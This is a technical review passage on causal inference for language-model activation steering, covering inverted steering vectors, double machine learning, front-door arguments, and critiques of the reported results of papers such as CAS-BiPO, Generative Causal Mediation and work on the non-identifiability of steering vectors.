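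Poor detection seems to account for many of these cases. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun examined 36 similar datasets on the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the two classes were better separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. Torop and colleagues cite a related paper by Braun and others as showing that anti-steerable examples occur mainly with vectors that detect the concept poorly. Poor detection cannot explain inverted vectors, which by definition detect the concept well. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Bas and Novak as showing that separation is not always a reliable guide to steering.

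Tan and colleagues suspected that their vectors had picked up spurious factors, such as the letter of the answer. They had balanced the letters, so that A and B each marked the matching answer half the time, but steering still worked better in one dataset when the matching answer was B, and in another when it was A. The letter and whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" together explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others.

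This pattern could arise simply because a push raises the score of A relative to B by the same amount on every question, regardless of the answers' content. Such a push would steer towards the behaviour when A is the matching answer and away from it when B is. Half the questions would then be anti-steerable, and the slopes would form two clusters. Tan and colleagues did find two clusters in many of the datasets that were hard to steer, and almost half the questions were anti-steerable in several of them.

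### Does confounding explain the reversals?

Balancing the letters removes any correlation between letter and label, so confounding by the letter cannot be the cause. A mean difference computed from balanced data can still favour one letter if the direction for the behaviour overlaps with a direction that affects the choice of letter. Other features of the questions may also remain confounded with the label. But in Braun's thesis, vectors computed from seven styles of prompt pointed in different directions, yet worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets, so quirks of a particular prompt style are unlikely to be the main problem.

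Marks and Tegmark tried to remove a correlated feature from their directions, with mixed results. The association between a city and its country accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" but falsehood in "Paris is not in France", so fitting the direction to both kinds of statement should cancel it. In the 13B model, adding the negated statements raised the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.77 to 0.85. Combining statements of the form "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" reduced the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, although it should have helped for the same reason.

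A correlated feature can also steer the model in the intended direction. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference between probable and improbable text that had nothing to do with facts. Steering the 13B model along this difference scored 0.70 on false Spanish statements and 0.54 on true ones. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

For inverted vectors, **correlated activations** inside the model are a plausible explanation. Suppose two heads have the same output X whenever the model reads ordinary text, and the concept score is

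Y = 2X₂ − X₁

On ordinary text Y = X, so both heads detect the concept perfectly and a regression on the first head alone gives a slope of 1. Pushing that head alone by 1 lowers Y by 1. The regression has the wrong sign because of omitted-variable bias from leaving out the second head. Pushing both heads by 1 raises Y by 1, while pushing the first by −1 and the second by 1 raises Y by 3. This would also explain why the modified ITI does better. A model could contain such heads if some of them restrain a behaviour that others promote, though nobody has shown that the inverted heads do this.

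**Compensation by later layers** could produce the same result. Steering makes one head inconsistent with the rest of the activations, and later layers may overcorrect. The negative representation responses are consistent with this explanation, but also with the two-head example if later heads read 2X₂ − X₁. Torop and colleagues call the response a "diagnostic correlate" of the vectors' causal roles rather than an explanation.

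**Nonlinearity** means that the effect of a push depends on its size or on the input. A small push might promote the concept while a larger one suppresses it. This pattern is less likely for the many inverted vectors that show a steady decline, although a rank correlation of −0.5 is also compatible with a curve that rises before it falls.

Gao and colleagues propose an explanation for why the effect varies between inputs. A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, the directions for some concepts must overlap. On their account, whether a push activates the target concept depends on the mix of concepts in the input, and one cannot determine that mix from the difference between two activation vectors. Their experiments on 100 concepts support the geometry they predict. This could explain anti-steerable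 examples, but variation between inputs does not by itself explain an inverted vector, which has the wrong effect on average.

Another possible cause is that the labels classify text the model reads, not text it writes. For example, a head could detect that an answer has already refused a request and make the model less likely to refuse again. Such a head would detect refusal very well, but steering with it would suppress refusal.

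Torop and colleagues measured the total effect of each push, which all of these explanations can fit. Two further measurements on the same heads would help to separate three of them. The first uses a very small push, or simply the gradient. The second uses a push large enough to show the reversal, but holds the later concept-detecting heads at the values they would have had without it. The predicted effects on the concept are:

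| Explanation | Very small push | Larger push, later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The head works against the concept, and other activations promote it | Lowers it | Still lowers it |
| Later heads overcorrect | Lowers it | Raises it |
| The response changes direction as the push grows | Raises it | Could go either way |

If the steered head normally acts through the later heads, holding them fixed removes its ordinary effect along with any compensation, and the measured effect would be close to zero. In that case, researchers could replace the head's output on one text with its real output on a matched text that shows the concept. Marks and Tegmark made this kind of replacement with whole activation vectors to find where a model represents truth. If the real output also suppresses the concept, the reversal is not just a reaction to an artificially large push.

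Researchers could test anti-steerable examples by asking each question twice, with the answers under A and B swapped, and comparing the slopes. If the slope changes sign after the swap, steering is acting on the letter. If it stays negative both times, the cause is the content of the question or how the model represents the behaviour.

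## Studies that identify causal effects without an instrument

Valid instruments are hard to find for real-world outcomes, such as a patient's recovery. The usual alternative is adjustment, which means measuring the confounder and comparing cases with the same value of it.

### Adjusting for a confounder that somebody measured

Suppose the burn ward records how severe each patient's burns are. With the same effects as in the first therapy example (2 points per session, starting from 70 for mild burns and 40 for severe ones), four patients have these results:

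| Burns | Sessions | Score | Sessions minus prediction | Score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 72 | −1 | −2 |
| Mild | 3 | 76 | 1 | 2 |
| Severe | 9 | 58 | −1 | −2 |
| Severe | 11 | 62 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary regression of score on sessions has a slope of −1.53. Double machine learning corrects this slope with two extra regressions. One predicts the number of sessions from severity, giving 2 for mild burns and 10 for severe burns. The other predicts the score from severity, giving 74 for mild burns and 60 for severe burns. The last two columns of the table show the differences between the actual values and these predictions. Regressing the leftover scores on the leftover sessions gives a slope of 2, the true effect.

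When severity is the only control, adding it to the ordinary regression would give the same answer. Double machine learning is useful when there are thousands of controls that may affect the outcome in complicated ways. A flexible method, such as a random forest, then makes both predictions. Each case is predicted by a model fitted to other cases, because an overfitted model would also remove variation that the final regression needs. The bias from imperfect predictions depends on products of their errors, so errors of about 0.1 add only about 0.01 to the bias.

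This adjustment doesn't help if the ward did not record severity. The best predictions are then the overall averages, 6 sessions and 67 points for everyone, and regressing the leftovers gives −1.53 again. Even a larger sample or a more flexible method cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody measured.

### The effect of one concept in a text

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes double machine learning for estimating how a single concept in a text affects its readers. One of his examples is a government office that answers requests in more or less respectful language. The procedure has five steps:

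1. Write pairs of texts that differ mainly in the concept, such as a more and a less respectful version of the same letter.
2. Run both versions through a language model and subtract one set of activations from the other.
3. Find the few directions, U, that account for most of these differences.
4. Split the activations h of each real letter into a concept coordinate, Z = Uᵀh, and a remainder, R.
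5. Estimate the effect of Z on the outcome by double machine learning, with R and the recipient's characteristics X as controls.

The last step assumes a partially linear model:

Y = θZ + g(X, R) + ζ

Z = m(X, R) + V

The concept has a linear effect θ, while the controls can affect the outcome through any function g. V is the part of the concept coordinate that the controls do not predict, and ζ is noise. One regression predicts Z from the controls, and the other predicts Y from them. (Sood uses the same symbol for the prediction of Y and for g, but they are different functions, because the prediction also includes the controls' effect through Z.)

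The procedure includes checks that can stop it before step 5. If two halves of the text pairs give very different directions, or the directions mostly track length, Sood concludes that the model has no usable direction for the concept. This rule seems sensible, but he reports no experiments, so it is unclear how many real concepts would pass these checks.

Sood treats θ as the effect of a coordinate in one model, not as a universal effect of respect. If U contains several directions, θ is a vector, and someone could steer along Uθ. Uθ would be the best direction within the span of U, but a better one might lie outside it.

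The hardest part is deciding whether to control for R. Subtracting the concept direction from the activations does not remove all information about the concept. In the earlier example with two activations that are always equal, let Z be the first and R the second. R then predicts Z perfectly, so V is always zero and the final regression cannot estimate a coefficient.

Controlling for R can also remove part of the effect. If respectful letters are longer and the extra explanation helps the recipient, holding length fixed leaves out that benefit. Sood calls the result a direct effect, which may or may not be what the office wants to know.

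R can even introduce bias where there was none. Suppose the respect in a letter (Z) and the time the official had for the case (U) are independent, and both make the letter longer:

R = Z + U

Y = Z + 2U

Regressing Y on Z alone gives 1, the true effect. Controlling for length changes the coefficient on Z to −1, since substituting U = R − Z gives Y = −Z + 2R. The sign changes because, among letters of the same length, the writers of more respectful ones had less time.

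Finally, R describes only the letter and omits the circumstances in which the official wrote it. If officials write more respectfully to people whose requests they have already decided to grant, and that decision cannot be inferred from the letter or the recipient's records, the estimate will still be confounded.

### Steered text as the treatment

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by generating texts and assigning them to readers at random. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* does this, using SAE features to steer the texts. Random assignment keeps the type of reader from confounding the comparison, but the texts may still differ in more than the intended feature.

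In one of the study's examples, a resident asks a city council to ban leaf blowers, and a language model writes a council member's reply while the researchers steer the model along a feature for insults. At strength 0 the reply supports the ban, at 0.2 it politely opposes the ban, and at 0.5 it insults the resident. If readers dislike the third reply, they may be reacting to the insults or to the lack of support for the ban.

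A good embedding, a long vector in which another network summarises a text, captures the insults along with everything else. Using it to control for the rest of the text leaves nothing to compare, because texts with the same embedding are either all insulting or all not insulting. The same would happen on the burn ward if every patient with mild burns had exactly 2 sessions and every patient with severe burns had exactly 10, because the leftover sessions would all be zero.

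The study's remedy is to remove information about the treatment from the embedding before using it as a control. One version predicts each coordinate of the embedding from the treatment and subtracts the prediction. The other drops the embedding's first principal component, which carries much of the information about the treatment.

To test this, the researchers took 300 texts from each of three collections: public comments at council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments. They had three language models reply to each text, steering three features in each of three layers per model at 25 strengths, which produced 607,500 replies. They measured how strongly each reply expressed its feature and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They simulated the outcomes with 200 different formulas, each with an average effect of 5.

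The table shows the average size of the error in the estimated effect:

| Model | Full embedding as control | Treatment subtracted from each coordinate | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

With the full embedding, the error is about four-fifths of the true effect, probably because the estimates shrink towards zero when the treatment has little variation left. Both remedies reduce the error considerably.

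These results exclude features that responded poorly to steering or made the text incoherent. For the excluded features in Qwen, subtracting the treatment gave an average error of 379, compared with 1.78 for the full embedding and 0.80 for dropping the first component. The standard deviation was 1,279, so a few extreme failures must account for most of that average.

The simulation also favours the method, because it generates outcomes from the embeddings only after subtracting the part that the treatment predicts. Suppose insults lower readers' agreement by 2 points, each extra word raises it by 0.1, and insulting replies average 50 words while polite ones average 60. The raw difference in agreement is −3, and controlling for length gives the correct −2. But subtracting each group's average length from the lengths of its replies leaves both groups with an average of zero, so controlling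 for this adjusted length gives −3 again.

In any linear model, adding controls that are uncorrelated with the treatment does not change the treatment's coefficient. The procedure therefore cannot correct for an average difference that steering created, such as shorter replies. The simulation does not reveal this limitation because outcomes built from the adjusted embeddings do not depend on such differences.

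The study proves that the error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features differ between the groups after controlling, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to them. In the length example, L = 0.1 and δ = 10, so the bound is 2, while the actual error is 1. The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that subtracting the treatment makes δ small. The experiments are good evidence against controlling for the full embedding but much weaker evidence for the proposed replacement. It may be safer to measure length, topic and the position a reply takes, and control for those directly.

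### The front-door method and residual connections

Judea Pearl's front-door method can handle a confounder that nobody measured. It needs a mediator, a variable that carries the entire effect of the treatment to the outcome. Suppose doctors order more therapy for patients with severe burns, but attendance also depends on transport and other matters unrelated to severity. Let U be severity, X the therapy ordered, M the sessions attended and Y the healing score, all measured from their averages:

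X = U + E₁

M = 0.5X + E₂

Y = 2M − 3U

U, E₁ and E₂ are independent with variance 1. Ordering one more unit of therapy raises the score by 0.5 × 2 = 1, but regressing Y on X gives −0.5. The front-door method regresses M on X, which gives 0.5, and then regresses Y on M and X, which gives a coefficient of 2 on M. The product of these two coefficients is 1, the true effect.

The method requires that:

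- X affects Y only through M;
- no hidden variable affects both X and M;
- controlling for X removes all confounding between M and Y;
- M still varies among cases with the same X.

In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) use a front-door argument to justify a steering method called CAS-BiPO. X is the prompt, the mediator H is the activations at one layer, and Y is the model's output. They argue that the prompt can affect the output only through H.

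Residual connections are a natural test of this argument. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its result, so information can bypass the layer's calculations. That information does not bypass H if H is the whole residual stream, since the connection carries that stream forward. But H must also include earlier positions in the text, because later attention layers read those too. Doan and colleagues write the output as a function of the activations at a single position, which leaves out the route through earlier positions.

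The argument is weaker for CAS-BiPO itself, which steers only some coordinates of the residual stream. Residual connections carry the other coordinates forward, so the prompt can also affect the output through those coordinates. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula applies to a subset of coordinates only if the subset contains every coordinate that mediates the behaviour, so they would need to show that the steered subset does.

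The condition that M must vary also fails, because the network is deterministic. A given prompt always produces the same activations, so H does not vary among cases with the same X. Doan and colleagues argue the opposite, that the condition holds because the network is a smooth deterministic function.

CAS-BiPO does not need the front-door argument. Its causal graph has no hidden confounder, and the formula simplifies to the output that the remaining layers produce from the edited activations, which researchers can measure directly. The evidence for CAS-BiPO therefore has to come from its steering results.

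CAS-BiPO builds on BiPO, which trains a steering vector to make preferred responses more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. CAS-BiPO also learns a mask that sets some coordinates of the vector to zero. Doan and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with another language model scoring three of the behaviours from 1 to 4. The fourth test measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, which steering was meant to prevent. At the highest strength, the results were:

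| Behaviour | BiPO | CAS-BiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| False statements score | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking score | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Complied with harmful requests | 0% | 1.7–2.3% |

Doan and colleagues report that CAS-BiPO keeps 97 to 100 per cent of BiPO's effectiveness on the scored behaviours. These percentages compare the scores, not the changes that steering produced. BiPO's power-seeking score was 1.79 with a push of −1 and 2.16 with a push of +1, so the unsteered score was probably about 2. On that basis, we calculate that CAS-BiPO kept about 92 per cent of BiPO's increase, which is still a good result.

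The masks also kept more coordinates than the headline figure of 10 to 30 per cent, which is the target. The sparsity levels that Doan and colleagues report imply that the masks kept 29 to 45 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

To check whether the mask had found the coordinates that matter, Doan and colleagues steered Llama at layer 15 and measured the changes at layer 16. They report that the mask's 1,092 coordinates, 26.7 per cent of the total, accounted for 94.3 per cent of the change. But the residual connection carries the steering vector into the same coordinates at layer 16, so these would probably change the most whichever coordinates the mask contained. The paper's average changes, 0.0381 for masked coordinates and 0.0174 for all coordinates, also imply a share of about 58 per cent, which conflicts with the reported 94.3 per cent. A better test would compare the model's behaviour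 when steered with this mask and with a random mask of the same size.

### Choosing components by their measured effect

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, also look for mediators, but they find them by intervening on the model. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), uses pairs of prompts that lead to contrasting responses, such as one that asks for prose and one that asks for verse. To find which attention heads to steer towards verse, they:

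1. Save the model's response to each prompt.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt.
3. Calculate how much more likely the saved verse response now is than the saved prose response.
4. Repeat this for every head and for 50 pairs of prompts, then rank the heads.
5. Steer the highest-ranked heads.

Step 3 measures the head's indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect that passes through that head. Unlike the front-door method, this measurement does not require the head to carry the whole effect, because the researchers set its output themselves and leave the prompt unchanged. The ranking should also exclude heads whose mean-difference vectors suppress the concept, since replacing their outputs would tend to make the verse response less likely.

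Testing heads one at a time takes many runs. A faster version, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the indirect effects of all heads from two forward passes and one backward pass. A third version sets each head's output to zero instead of replacing it.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared these rankings with rankings by linear probes and with random choices. They used three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters and steered them on three tasks: refusing harmless requests, being more critical of users' work, and writing in verse. For each ranking they tried 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

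The table shows our averages of their success rates over the three models when they steered with mean-difference vectors:

| Task | Replacing the output | Attribution patching | Setting to zero | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 42% | 40% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Less sycophancy | 76% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Verse | 36% | 37% | 26% | 15% | 14% |

Across all three steering methods in the study, the average success rate was 40 per cent for both replacement and attribution patching, 34 per cent for probes, 27 per cent for random heads and 26 per cent for setting outputs to zero. These averages include many poor settings. With the best settings, steering at most 5 per cent of the heads succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in every combination of model and task except refusal in SOLAR, the smallest model.

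Choosing heads with probes sometimes worked better than choosing them by replacement. In Qwen, overwriting each chosen head's output with its average on verse prompts succeeded 45 per cent of the time for heads chosen with probes and 20 per cent for heads chosen by replacement. The replacement ranking measures the effect of changing one head by itself, which may not predict the effect of changing many heads at once with a stronger push.

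The sycophancy result also needs care. In the contrasting prompts, a user says that they love or hate a haiku and asks for a critique. Steering therefore makes the model respond as if the user disliked the poem, and it gives more criticism because it still follows the user's opinion. In Qwen, steering a random 3 per cent of heads was enough for a 100 per cent success rate. On a separate dataset, in which experts state their opinions, steering for less sycophancy succeeded only 10 to 30 per cent of the time. Success rates on new data were 40 to 80 per cent for refusal and 20 to 80 per cent for verse.

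Steering every head at once worked equally well for some models and tasks. A measured causal effect is a good reason to steer a head, but it does not imply that the other heads are irrelevant or that steering requires finding the right heads.

### Why many vectors can have the same effect

A vector can change a model's behaviour as intended without being the model's direction for that behaviour. Suppose a formality score is 2h₁, where h₁ is the first of two activations. Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 2, and so does adding (1, 5), because the score doesn't depend on the second activation.

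*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's next-word scores with respect to the activations at one layer. If Jv₀ = 0, the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the output. A researcher cannot distinguish them by testing outputs, even with the ability to try any edit at that layer. This goes further than the earlier result that ordinary prompts leave the effects of edits undetermined.

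The proof assumes that such a v₀ exists. A model with 4,000 activations and 50,000 possible next words could have a J with no exact null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on research suggesting that outputs respond mainly to a small number of directions. The same v₀ would also have to work for every prompt, even though J differs between prompts. Vectors with nearly the same effect are therefore more plausible than vectors with exactly the same effect.

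Their second argument is that directions depend on the choice of coordinates, but they acknowledge that this does not give two equivalent vectors for one fixed model.

If the outcome is a single number, such as a formality score, J is not needed. Let γ be the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Changing a steering vector by any vector at right angles to γ leaves its first-order effect unchanged, and in a layer with 4,000 activations these vectors form a space of 3,999 dimensions. The gradient is still unique for a given model, prompt and set of coordinates. In the two-activation example, experiments would show that γ = (2, 0), although (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer equally well.

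The causal direction can therefore be identified even when many vectors would produce the same gain. The choice among those vectors depends on their side effects. If the second activation affects accuracy, steering with (1, 5) may make the text formal but inaccurate.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness and humour, then added random vectors at right angles to them. They scored each generated text from 0 to 1 using word lists and stylistic features. On average, scores with and without the random vector differed by only 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

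They also steered with the random vectors alone and report 95 to 100 per cent of the original efficacy, with some values slightly above 100. But their theory predicts an efficacy near zero, because a vector that can be added to v without changing the output should have no effect by itself.

More likely, the original vectors barely changed the scores. The reported efficacy appears to be a ratio of scores, not of changes from the unsteered model. If unsteered text scores 0.80 and the original vector raises the score to 0.82, a random vector that has no effect would still get 0.80/0.82, or 98 per cent. The results would need to include how far each vector moved the score from its unsteered value.

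A test on the next-word scores has a similar problem. Adding a random vector v₀ to v changed the scores 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing v with another random vector of the same length. Venkatesh and Kurapath take ratios below 1 as support for their theory. But because v + v₀ still contains v and the replacement does not, we calculate that the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction.

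In further tests with four types of prompt, adding the random vector changed the scores by 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations. All 24 results were above 0.2, the limit that Venkatesh and Kurapath use for a negligible difference. The algebra is still a good reason not to treat a successful steering vector as unique, but these experiments do not show how much such a vector can vary in practice without changing its effect.

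*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, listed at ICLR 2026, repeats the 95 to 100 per cent figure and proposes assumptions that could single out one vector, including sparsity, statistical independence, and consistency across layers. These assumptions would have to be justified separately, because two vectors with the same effect on the output can't be told apart from the output alone.

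### Average effects and individual cases

Pearl distinguishes between questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. An example of a question about association is whether a direction predicts formal text, and one about intervention is whether steering along that direction makes text more formal on average. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether a particular answer would have been formal if one head's output had been different.

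An average effect does not answer counterfactual questions about individual prompts. If steering raises the share of correct answers from 60 to 70 per cent, it may have corrected 10 per cent of all answers and spoiled none, or corrected 40 per cent and spoiled 30 per cent. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the model on the same prompts with and without the edit, keeping any random choices in text generation the same. GCM makes this kind of comparison when it replaces a head's output on one prompt.

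A randomised experiment, successful adjustment or a valid front-door analysis can estimate the average effect, either overall or within a group of similar people. Nobody can rerun a patient's recovery or a reader's first encounter with a letter, so these methods can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered with a different treatment without further assumptions about how the effect varies from person to person.
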